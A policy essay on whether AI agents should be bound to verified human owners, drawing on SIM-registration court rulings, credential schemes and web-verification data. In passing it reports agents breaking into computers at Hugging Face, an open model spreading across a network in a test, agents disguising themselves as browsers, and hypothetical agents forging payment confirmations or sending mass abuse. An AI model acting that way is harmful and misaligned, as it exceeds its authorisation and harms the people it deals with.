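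The law gave prosecutors something to charge Sultan with, but the registry did not unmask him, since his face was in the video. More than 40 per cent of Tanzanian phone owners use a SIM card registered to someone else, so prosecutors could have brought similar charges against many people. Whistleblowers and people seeking confidential advice face the more direct risk of being traced. Breyer argues in *No right to anonymous communications?* that they "often fall silent without the protection of anonymity", though he was a party to the case that prompted the remark.

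### The German ruling

In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by six votes to one against Patrick and Jonas Breyer, two German users of prepaid SIM cards who had challenged mandatory registration of the cards. The law required operators to store each customer's phone number, name, address, date of birth and contract date, and in some cases the handset's number. Operators had to delete this data by the end of the calendar year after the contract ended.

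Both sides agreed that storing the data interfered with the right to private life, so the court had to decide whether the interference was proportionate. It called the interference "while not trivial, of a rather limited nature". The stored data contained nothing highly personal and no record of individual calls. Nobody could follow a person's movements or build a profile of them from this data alone. The court contrasted this with earlier cases about location tracking, call records, and fingerprints and DNA that the police had kept indefinitely.

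They then looked at who could obtain the data. German law has what its Constitutional Court calls a double door. One provision lets the operator or the Federal Network Agency release the data, and the authority requesting it needs separate legal power to obtain it. Officials may request only the data they need and must erase any they don't. The agency logs every automated search, and independent data protection authorities can inspect the logs. The majority found these safeguards sufficient for such a limited set of data.

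The Breyers had also argued that nobody had shown that registration reduces crime, and that people could avoid it with false names or foreign cards. The court replied that registration "strongly simplifies and accelerates" investigations, and that a law can be useful even if some people evade it. It did not ask for crime figures. It also gave Germany more freedom because European countries disagreed about registration. According to EDRi's *ECtHR* (2020), 15 Council of Europe members had such a rule and 32 did not.

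Judge Ranzoni, who dissented, thought the majority had underestimated how much a name and a phone number reveal together. Separately they reveal little, but together they allow officials to link a person to every call or message already on file. He also objected that officials could use the register for matters as minor as undeclared work. The authority requesting the data decided whether its request was lawful, which in his view left it to check itself. People who never learned of a search could hardly complain about it, and he thought it unrealistic to expect data protection offices to review some 35 million data sets.

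Vermeulen (2020), a legal researcher at Ghent University, defended the outcome against Ranzoni, although she said the majority had used EU case law selectively. Ranzoni is more persuasive on the safeguards, because an inspector who samples a few hundred log entries may catch an official who looks up an ex-wife but is unlikely to notice a whole agency asking for more data than it needs.

The judgment offers only limited support for registration. The court examined the law as it stood in 2008, when operators did not have to check identity documents. Germany added that duty in 2016, after finding false details on a massive scale in operators' databases. The court also declined to decide whether freedom of expression includes a right to use phones anonymously, and it set only a minimum standard of protection, which national courts can exceed. Less than three weeks later, Romania's Constitutional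 Court unanimously rejected a registration rule that the government had introduced by emergency ordinance, supposedly to improve the 112 emergency number.

### The Mexican ruling

Mexico's second register, created by a law of April 2021, went further than Germany's. It would have required people to provide fingerprints and facial data to use their phone line, according to the Mexican Supreme Court's *Padrón de personas usuarias de telefonía celular (PANAUT)* (2025). The data protection institute and a group of senators challenged the law, and the institute argued, among other things, that it violated the interests of children.

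On 25 April 2022 the court declared the whole scheme invalid. Its main reason, according to a statement that day, was that other measures would protect public safety equally well with less harm to privacy (SCJN, 2022). Nine judges voted for this result, according to a separate opinion by Justice Ríos Farjat. Chief Justice Arturo Zaldívar also thought the data would be poorly protected, and Vocero reports that he warned the rule would lead to more phone thefts. A criminal who cannot safely register a phone may prefer to steal one registered to somebody else.

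The two courts examined different data. The German register held names, addresses and dates of birth, while the Mexican one would also have held biometric data. The European court had classed fingerprints as more sensitive, so a German register that included them would have faced a stricter test there too.

The two courts also applied different tests. The Mexican judges asked whether something less intrusive would work equally well, and the law failed that test. The Breyers had made a similar argument, that the police could easily identify suspects by other means, but the European court did not work through the alternatives. It asked whether Germany had struck a fair balance and, as an international court, left the government some room to decide.

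Data security also carried different weight in the two cases. The Breyers had warned of leaks in general but had not alleged any particular weakness in how operators stored the data, while Zaldívar treated weak security as a reason to strike down the Mexican law.

The Mexican court struck down the whole law, including the duty to give a name, and did not say in its statement whether a register of names alone would have survived. It is therefore too simple to conclude that courts allow the collection of names but not fingerprints.

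### Mexico in 2026 and Mauritius

Mexico is now trying roughly that. Under the current rules, customers must link each line, prepaid or on contract, to a valid identity document and their CURP, the code that identifies each person in the population register. El Cronista explains that rumours of a Supreme Court ban on this register are false and confuse it with the one the court struck down in 2022.

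Registration deadlines depended on a number's last digit, and numbers ending in 7 had until 30 November. A suspended line can still receive earthquake alerts and call the emergency services and two public helplines, according to Cuarto Poder's *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre* (2026). The regulator expects people to register about 119 million lines, of which around 11 million were still unregistered as of 5 December.

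According to El Cronista, the government says that registration does not let it track phones or read messages. That may be true of the register itself, but it doesn't answer Ranzoni's objection. If investigators obtain a phone's location from the operator by other means, they can use the register to find out whose phone it is.

Mauritius, by contrast, dropped its registration rule in December 2024, weeks after an election brought in a new government. Its order to delete customers' photographs shows that a government can reverse such a policy, but operators can delete only the copies they still control, not any that had already been stolen.

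### What an agent's log reveals

The logs of an agent's actions are a greater privacy risk than the identity registry, which need not become more intrusive to cover agents. The identity company that checked Ruth, the teacher who wanted Saturday concert tickets, holds her name, her licence number and a reference number, while the logs show what her agent did.

Suppose Ruth tells her agent that she can't go on Friday because she has a hospital appointment. She lets it read her calendar to find a free evening, and asks for seats near the aisle because her sister walks with a stick. If she had phoned the box office instead, her phone company would have recorded only a four-minute call.

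| | German subscriber record, 2008 | Call record | Log of Ruth's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she contacted, and when | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where she was | Home address only | Roughly, from the phone mast | Often, from her calendar |
| What she wanted | No | No | Yes, in her own words |
| What documents she used | No | No | Yes, if the agent read them |
| What she bought | No | No | Yes |

The log in the third column has none of the features that made the German register acceptable in Strasbourg. It contains highly personal information, records individual communications and would let anyone who read a year of it build a detailed profile. *Breyer* therefore offers some support for a law requiring a register of agents' principals, but very little for one requiring companies to keep agents' logs for the police. Germany's Constitutional Court made a similar distinction under German law. In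 2010 it struck down a duty to store everyone's call data for six months, but in 2012 it largely accepted the storage of subscribers' names.

Removing the text of Ruth's messages would not solve the problem, because someone could still infer sensitive facts about her from the list of services her agent contacted. That list could include a cancer clinic, a debt adviser and a divorce lawyer in the same week.

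The June draft of the AI AGENT Act gives these logs to the user, who may delete them. Delaware's draft would let officials audit everything a company's agent receives or produces, but only if the company has volunteered to participate.

A fair investigation needs some record, but a second company doesn't have to hold a copy of Ruth's logs. The firm that hosts her agent could calculate a hash of each log entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry, and send only the hashes to an independent body. If she later disputed the Friday tickets, the host would release the one entry in which she asked for Saturday, and the independent body could confirm that nobody had edited it. The host would need to mix random data into each entry before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short message and test the guess against its hash. If the host deleted a log, the independent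 body couldn't recover it from the hashes.

### A pseudonym that a court can open

The most common compromise is to let the agent show a pseudonym while the issuer keeps the principal's name and reveals it only when legally compelled, as a bank does with card payments. In the version Arbel and colleagues propose, each action carries a signature that investigators can trace from the agent's limited key to the company's master key and then to the human owner.

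Their scheme may be less private than a card payment, though. They also want the companies that agents act through to disclose their owners at formation and to record later changes of ownership publicly. If anyone can read those entries, the camera seller can look up the owner's name without going to court. To match the privacy of a card payment, the registry would have to hide owners' names from ordinary users.

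A pseudonym that never changes also threatens privacy. If Ruth's agent shows the number 7731 to every shop, the shops can combine their records and learn nearly everything she buys. Once she gives one shop her name for a delivery, they can all link it to those records. The issuer could prevent this by giving her a different pseudonym for each shop, but then a shop that banned her for fraud could not warn the others by sharing her number.

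Suppose the marketplace in Leeds had required such a credential, and Marlow had shown the pseudonym M-52. After the lens disappears, the seller gives the marketplace the signed agreement and the forged payment confirmation. The marketplace verifies the signature and suspends M-52 at once, without needing to know whose pseudonym it is.

She needs the wrongdoer's name to get her £1,400 back. She can go to the police, who may have more urgent cases. In England she can also ask a court to order the identity company to disclose the name, even though the company did nothing wrong. But she would normally have to pay the company's costs as well as her own, which would rarely be worth it for one lens. An English order may not be enough if the company is based abroad.

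If a judge makes the order, the identity company finds M-52 in its records, releases one name and address, and logs the disclosure. The man in Bristol then learns of the claim and can reply that he told Marlow only to compare prices. To test that reply, the court needs the relevant part of the host's log. It should have to order that separately, because the log reveals far more than the name. If the man had rented the account from a student for £20, the company would release the student's name instead.

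The judge has to decide on the first order before anyone has proved fraud, and disclosure cannot be undone. A violent man could buy something from his ex-wife, who trades under a pseudonym, then invent a complaint and ask for her address. So the court should ask for evidence, such as the forged confirmation, and might send the name only to the police or a lawyer. Advance notice would let the woman object, but it would also give Marlow's owner time to sell the lens, so some notices would have to wait.

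Registered SIM cards already work like this. A stranger sees the phone number, and the operator knows the name. The German system shows that a pseudonym gives people little protection from the state if officials can look up the name behind it without a judge's approval. A law that allowed automated searches of the identity company's records would recreate that system for agents, however good the cryptography was. Requiring a court order for each name would be slower, but it would make mass searches impractical.

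*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* proposes a system for China in which the information linking an agent to a name is split between two bodies. This protects against a thief who breaks into only one of them, but offers less protection against a government that controls both.

### Proof of one fact

Many transactions do not require a name. A shop selling wine needs to know that the buyer is an adult, and a camera seller may only need to know that somebody will pay her if the deal goes wrong. A credential can contain several signed facts and let its holder prove one of them while hiding the rest. Google began adding this feature to its Wallet app in 2025 for age checks, using zero-knowledge proofs.

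This protects privacy only if each proof looks different from the last. If the holder shows the same signature every time, websites can recognise it as they would a name. Facts that are harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. In a town of 60,000 people, perhaps 400 are women aged 43, and only one of those may be a vet.

The drawback is that a victim doesn't know whom to sue. If Marlow had proved only that its owner was over 18, the seller he robbed would know only that he was an adult. If it had proved that he had paid the marketplace a £2,000 deposit, she could claim against the deposit without knowing who he was. He could still pay another deposit and try again.

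### Proof of being human

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues go further in *Personhood Credentials* (2024), proposing a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each website. The websites cannot link these pseudonyms even if they pool their records, and the issuer cannot see where people use their credentials.

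One way to build this is to keep a secret number *s* on the person's phone and calculate

pseudonym = *H*(*s*, name of the website)

where *H* is a hash function. The phone also proves, without revealing *s*, that *s* belongs to one of the people the issuer has accepted. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one website and an unrelated one everywhere else. A thief who copied the issuer's records might learn who had a credential, but not what they had done with it.

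Enrolment is more intrusive. To give each person only one credential, the issuer must recognise people who come back for another, by checking either a state register or their biometric data. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, began scanning people's irises before the 2024 paper and had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. A system that hides people's names very well from websites can therefore raise the same objection as Mexico's register.

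The European Union is taking a different route with digital identity wallets, which start from a government's record of who someone is. Member states have until the end of 2026 to offer residents a wallet, which must support pseudonyms and let people choose which facts to share. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the signatures planned for the wallets would let websites and issuers link a person's uses of the wallet by comparing records. Personhood credentials are meant to prevent such linking.

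Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for an AI agent. In Marlow's case, the seller would have known that some human had vouched for the agent, but not who he was. No court could have ordered the issuer to identify him, because the issuer would not have known either.

This still gives limited accountability. The marketplace could ban the man in Bristol, and to return he would need another person's credential rather than a new phone number for 10p. Creating 10,000 fake accounts on one platform would take 10,000 people's credentials, which at £20 each would cost £200,000. But Marlow's owner needed only one account. He would have kept the lens and could have bought another credential for £20.

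## How far the SIM evidence applies to AI agents

A fraudster could rent someone else's verified identity for an agent, much as he can for a SIM card. But agents differ greatly from SIM cards in other ways, some of which favour binding while others make it nearly impossible to enforce.

### Copies and swarms

An operator has to activate each SIM card before it works, but copying an AI agent takes one command. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can copy a model or an API key indefinitely and that nothing in the cryptography distinguishes the copies. In a description quoted by Arbel and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents by itself.

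Registering every copy of an agent, as governments do with SIM cards, would therefore be impractical. Under a workable rule, each principal would register once and use that credential for all its agents. But a fraudster could then spread the cost of one false identity over many agents. If he rents a student's account for £20 and runs 5,000 agents on it, the identity costs him 0.4p per agent.

Some governments make this harder by limiting how many SIM cards one person may hold. Few people have a legitimate use for 240 phone numbers, but a retailer may well need thousands of agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one, though that count includes ordinary scripts as well as AI agents.

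It would make more sense to limit what one principal's agents can do in total. If a new customer's agents could together make deals worth at most £500 a day, 5,000 agents could steal no more than one could. A marketplace could enforce this limit on its own site, but enforcing it across several marketplaces would require them to share data about their customers. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to limit the rate of automated requests without tying any request to a particular sender.

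When a platform catches one of the 5,000 agents under a single credential, cancelling the credential stops them all, provided that the services they use check for cancellations. But binding is still less promising overall because agents are so easy to copy. A fraudster needs only one false name, and a limit on agents per person would hurt honest businesses first.

### Agents without a provider

A SIM card can't connect to a network unless a licensed operator allows it, so a government can enforce registration by giving orders to a few companies. Many commercial agents similarly depend on a model provider that could cut off their developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, found that 23 were fully closed and that most relied mainly on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

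Nobody has that power over an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. Such models also take little computing power to run. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested six of them on questions about several hundred web pages, which took about four hours of processing on data-centre chips. Answering questions is easier than bargaining with strangers, but in the Anthropic test that Blycha and colleagues cite, an openly available model spread across a whole network.

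This is the biggest difference between agents and SIM cards, and it makes binding much less promising against anyone determined to avoid it. But such a person's agent still needs other people's services. Marlow, for example, had to use a marketplace to reach the camera seller.

### Agents abroad

A foreign SIM card comes with a foreign number, which can look odd to the victim, but an agent has no country code. The man in Bristol could have rented Marlow from a firm in a country with no binding rule without the seller noticing. National laws about who may run an agent are therefore easier to avoid than national SIM laws.

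The companies that make agents are concentrated in fewer countries. Of the 30 products in the *Index*, 21 come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from Chinese companies, so two governments could regulate most of the best-known providers. A British law could also require the marketplace to ask for a credential no matter where the agent runs. The marketplace would then have to decide which foreign identity companies to trust. If it accepted even one that checked its customers carelessly, fraudsters everywhere would get their credentials from that company.

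### Business agents and their records

SIM registration mostly affected individuals, some of whom had no identity documents. Companies probably use a larger share of agents than of SIM cards. Thirteen of the 30 products in the *Index* are platforms for automating business tasks. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa expects business purchases, particularly automatic invoice payments, to be among the first uses to catch on commercially.

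These are only indirect signs, and the mix is changing. In *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), Mastercard's head of product attributes the recent growth in shopping by agents to personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

A company on a public register can prove who it is without an identity card, so tying business agents to verified companies would exclude fewer people. But it would also be less useful, because firms that trade with each other usually know each other's names already.

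The detail in an agent's log also helps, though it reduces privacy much more than a SIM register does. It helps most with honest mistakes, and little if a fraudster runs his own agent and holds the only copy of the log.

### How agents identify themselves to websites

A phone must identify its SIM card to the network to use its subscription, but an agent can visit most websites without revealing that it is an agent. Only seven of the 30 products in the *Index* published a stable name and a range of internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that websites could verify them.

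Agents that give their real names often lose access. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under various names. When their software called itself ChatGPT-User, 21 per cent of the sites refused it but served the same software when it claimed to be Chrome. Only 5.7 per cent refused an unknown research bot. The researchers also compared each agent with a person's full browser on a smaller group of sites, and 61 per cent of the refusals there disappeared when the software claimed to be Chrome.

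They then used Anthropic's own page-fetching agent, which websites can recognise by its published addresses, to request 180 pages that their imitation of it had been refused, and it received 77 per cent of them. Most of these sites were evidently blocking the unverified use of the agent's name rather than the agent itself. This is good evidence that verification can be useful, at least for reading pages. But the websites verified only Anthropic and learned nothing about the person who wanted the page.

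Websites can also try to detect agents that don't identify themselves. *FP-Agent* (2026) argues that voluntary signing is ineffective because some browsing agents don't. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the technical details of requests from six agents. Browser Use broke the normal rules for a group of browser headers in 89 per cent of its requests, while Skyvern looked almost like a person's browser. A marketplace could use such clues to ask only suspicious visitors for a credential, which would spare most human users. But the clues reveal only which software is in use, and developers can remove them.

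Undeclared agents also make agents hard to count. Fortune (2026) reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 per cent in a year, or almost eightyfold, from a very small base. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* puts such agents at 1.7 per cent of AI-driven traffic in 2025. Both figures come from the security company HUMAN, which can count only the agents it recognises.

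### Where companies could check an agent

Even if nobody controls an agent's software, a company whose services it needs can refuse to deal with it.

Payment networks have the strongest link to a named person, because a bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets approved agents give merchants information about the consumer they are acting for. Visa reports that banks have completed live purchases by agents in Europe using passkeys, which replace passwords. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that belongs to one user and carries that user's spending rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Mastercard Anticipates Surge in AI Agents Driving Digital Commerce*.

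One approval can cover many payments. Roberts describes a Mastercard demonstration in which a woman who makes granola bars gives her agent $400 for an advertising campaign, and the agent buys images, music and a script as well as the advertising. In November Visa launched a new version of its agent wallet, which uses payment credentials to verify agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

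Few people use these schemes yet. Visa announced in December 2025 that agents had completed "hundreds" of transactions. By October 2026 it had nearly 50 live AI partners, Hobart-Williams reports, but its chief executive still called the business "very small". Visa did not disclose how many of the 281 billion transactions it processed that year came from agents. Mastercard said in 2025 that all its US cardholders would be able to use Agent Pay by the holiday season. In July 2026 it cited an estimate that agents handle 0.4 per cent of online purchases worldwide, or 0.2 per cent by value.

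A check on payments would not have caught Marlow, who never paid.

Large platforms can check agents whether or not the agents are making a payment. In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs part of each request with the matching private key. Akamai, which protects other companies' websites, verifies the signature and lets each website allow, delay, challenge or block the agent. Cloudflare has a similar programme. Together, the two companies handle traffic for 49 per cent of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested and account for 75 per cent of the refusals. They could therefore introduce a check across about half of the popular web without any new law.

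However, CHEQ, a company that sells bot detection, points out that the key identifies the agent's vendor but not who the agent is acting for. To find the principal, someone would have to ask the vendor, much as the police ask a phone company who owns a number.

eBay has taken a blunter approach. From 20 February 2026 its user agreement has banned third-party agents that buy things for consumers, according to EMARKETER's *Mastercard Trends & Statistics*. That removes the agents whose owners obey the rules, and leaves eBay with those that pose as people.

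Cloud companies could verify the identity of whoever rents their machines. A laptop can run one copy of Marlow, but 5,000 copies would probably need rented hardware, so this check would work better against large-scale abuse. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

The working schemes mostly identify software, not the people or companies behind it. Cloudflare rents out browsers that run in its data centres. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that this service does not itself qualify as a "verified bot", but an application built on it can if its owner directs the traffic and always identifies itself. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block has deployed a system that gives running programs short-lived identities. Before issuing one, this kind of system checks details such as which machine the program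 is on, but it does not check anyone's identity documents.

Model providers can check the customers who build agents on their models. In April 2025 OpenAI began verifying organisations that want to use certain advanced models through its API. A person must show a government identity document for the organisation, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A nominee could verify about four organisations a year, but each could run many agents. Anyone running an open-weight model avoids the check.

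### What an unbound agent can still do

An agent with no credential, running on a laptop, can read most websites by identifying itself as Chrome. It can email strangers, or open an account in a human-sounding name with a phone verification that costs pennies in many countries. It can also break into badly protected computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

An agent can also pay for things through x402, an open payment protocol. A website requests payment and the agent sends a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* notes that this requires no account or human approval. The protocol does not have to be anonymous, because it can also carry card payments, and Mastercard has built its own tool on it.

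So far, agents have used x402 mainly for tiny sums. The blockchain data company Bitquery counted 18.3 million payments worth $2.6 billion on five blockchains in August 2026. Almost 90% of that money went through a single contract that moves funds between blockchains. Agents on two of the networks, Base and Polygon, made about 70% of the payments but moved only about $57,000, or less than half a cent per payment. An unbound agent can buy data this way, but it would struggle to buy a camera because few camera shops take stablecoins.

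### Three possible mandates

A government could require binding for all agents, for agents that take certain high-stakes actions, or for companies that offer agents to others. We assume that high-stakes actions include opening financial accounts and making deals worth more than £500. We also assume that companies offering agents would have to verify their customers, sign their agents' requests and keep logs.

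The table applies each rule to three cases. The fraud is Marlow's theft of the £1,400 lens. In the harassment case, a school governor in Derby votes to close a school, and the father of one of its pupils has an agent that writes her 400 abusive messages. They arrive in one night from 60 new accounts. The honest error is Ruth's purchase of $188 tickets for the wrong day.

| Case | All agents | Listed actions | Companies that offer agents |
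|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Owner must register, but can pose as a human or use another name | Marketplace must check the agent before the deal, but it can pose as a human | Company can name its customer; no help if he runs Marlow himself |
| Harassment | Same weaknesses, and platforms would have to check every agent that posts | Not covered | Company can close the account and name its customer; no help if he runs the agent himself |
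| Honest error | Ruth must register, although the payment company already knows her | Not covered, because the sum is too small | Company must keep the log that shows what went wrong |

The rule for listed actions works best against the fraud because the marketplace could require payment through its own system, not just a name, before the seller posts anything worth more than £500. Marlow's forged confirmation would then be useless, even if nobody realised that Marlow was an agent. But the fraudster could switch to cheaper lenses or persuade sellers to finish the deal by email.

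It does nothing about the harassment, since sending a message is not a high-stakes action in itself. A government could add mass messaging to the list, defined as, say, more than 100 messages a day to strangers. The man in Derby might then send seven messages from each of his 60 accounts. The platform would have to detect that the accounts were linked, which it could also do without a credential.

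The rule for companies deals with harassment better. If the agent's requests carry its provider's signature, the platform can report the messages to the provider, which can stop the abuse from all 60 accounts within minutes by closing one customer's account. The provider doesn't have to reveal the customer's identity to the governor or the platform, and the police can ask for his name later. Governments enforce SIM registration in a similar way, by placing the duty on a limited number of companies that have something to lose. The rule depends on the signature, because without it nobody would know which provider to contact.

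Identity is irrelevant to Ruth's case. Honest errors are also likely to be common. In a shopping test that Visa (2026) published in November, 22 models had to infer what a customer wanted and choose accordingly. They failed 42.8 per cent of the time, and even the best model failed more than one attempt in six. A duty to keep logs would help Ruth show that she had asked for Saturday, but a rule requiring agents to confirm the date before buying non-refundable tickets would help her more.

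A duty on companies, together with checks on a short list of actions, would cover most of what anyone can enforce. A rule for all agents would add one large group, people who run agents for themselves and don't use them for any listed action. No provider would be checking these people, so the dishonest ones could ignore the rule, while honest ones would have to register a program that sorts their email. It is hard to see what would justify that extra burden.

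### What a pilot should measure

A government could try this combination with a few marketplaces and providers before making it compulsory. It should publish the market price of a false principal, because the price shows how much trouble the rule causes fraudsters. Testers should check whether the false credentials they buy work, as University of Cambridge researchers did with phone verifications. They should also record how long each credential lasts and how many agents it supports.

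The share of incidents traced to the right party is easy to exaggerate. Suppose victims report 1,000 incidents, and the agent had a credential in 400 of them. Investigators get a name in 360 cases, but only 270 of the names belong to the person responsible. The organisers could truthfully claim to have found a name in 90 per cent of cases involving a credential, even though only 27 per cent of all reported incidents were traced to the person responsible. An independent reviewer should check a sample of the names and ask how often bank records would have led to the same person anyway. Someone would also need to watch similar marketplaces outside the pilot, in case the fraudsters had moved there.

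Wrongful refusals have to be found by testing, because people who give up seldom complain. Checking sites' published rules is not enough, since Chen and colleagues found that 88 per cent of refusals of agents fetching pages for users came from sites whose published instructions for bots did not exclude those agents. A pilot should use honest testers, including some with foreign passports or documents about to expire, and make the same request with and without a credential.

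Even a low error rate can affect many people. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and the check wrongly refuses 2 per cent of honest ones, it turns away about 20 honest requests for every fraudulent one it stops. The pilot should also count people who tried to register and failed, because they never get to make a request.

Finally, the organisers should count every disclosure of data, listing names and logs separately. For each one, they should record who asked, for what offence, whether a judge approved it and whether it led to a charge or a repayment. They should also record how many people's data it covered. Otherwise, a request that released one person's address would count the same as one that released 40,000 people's addresses.
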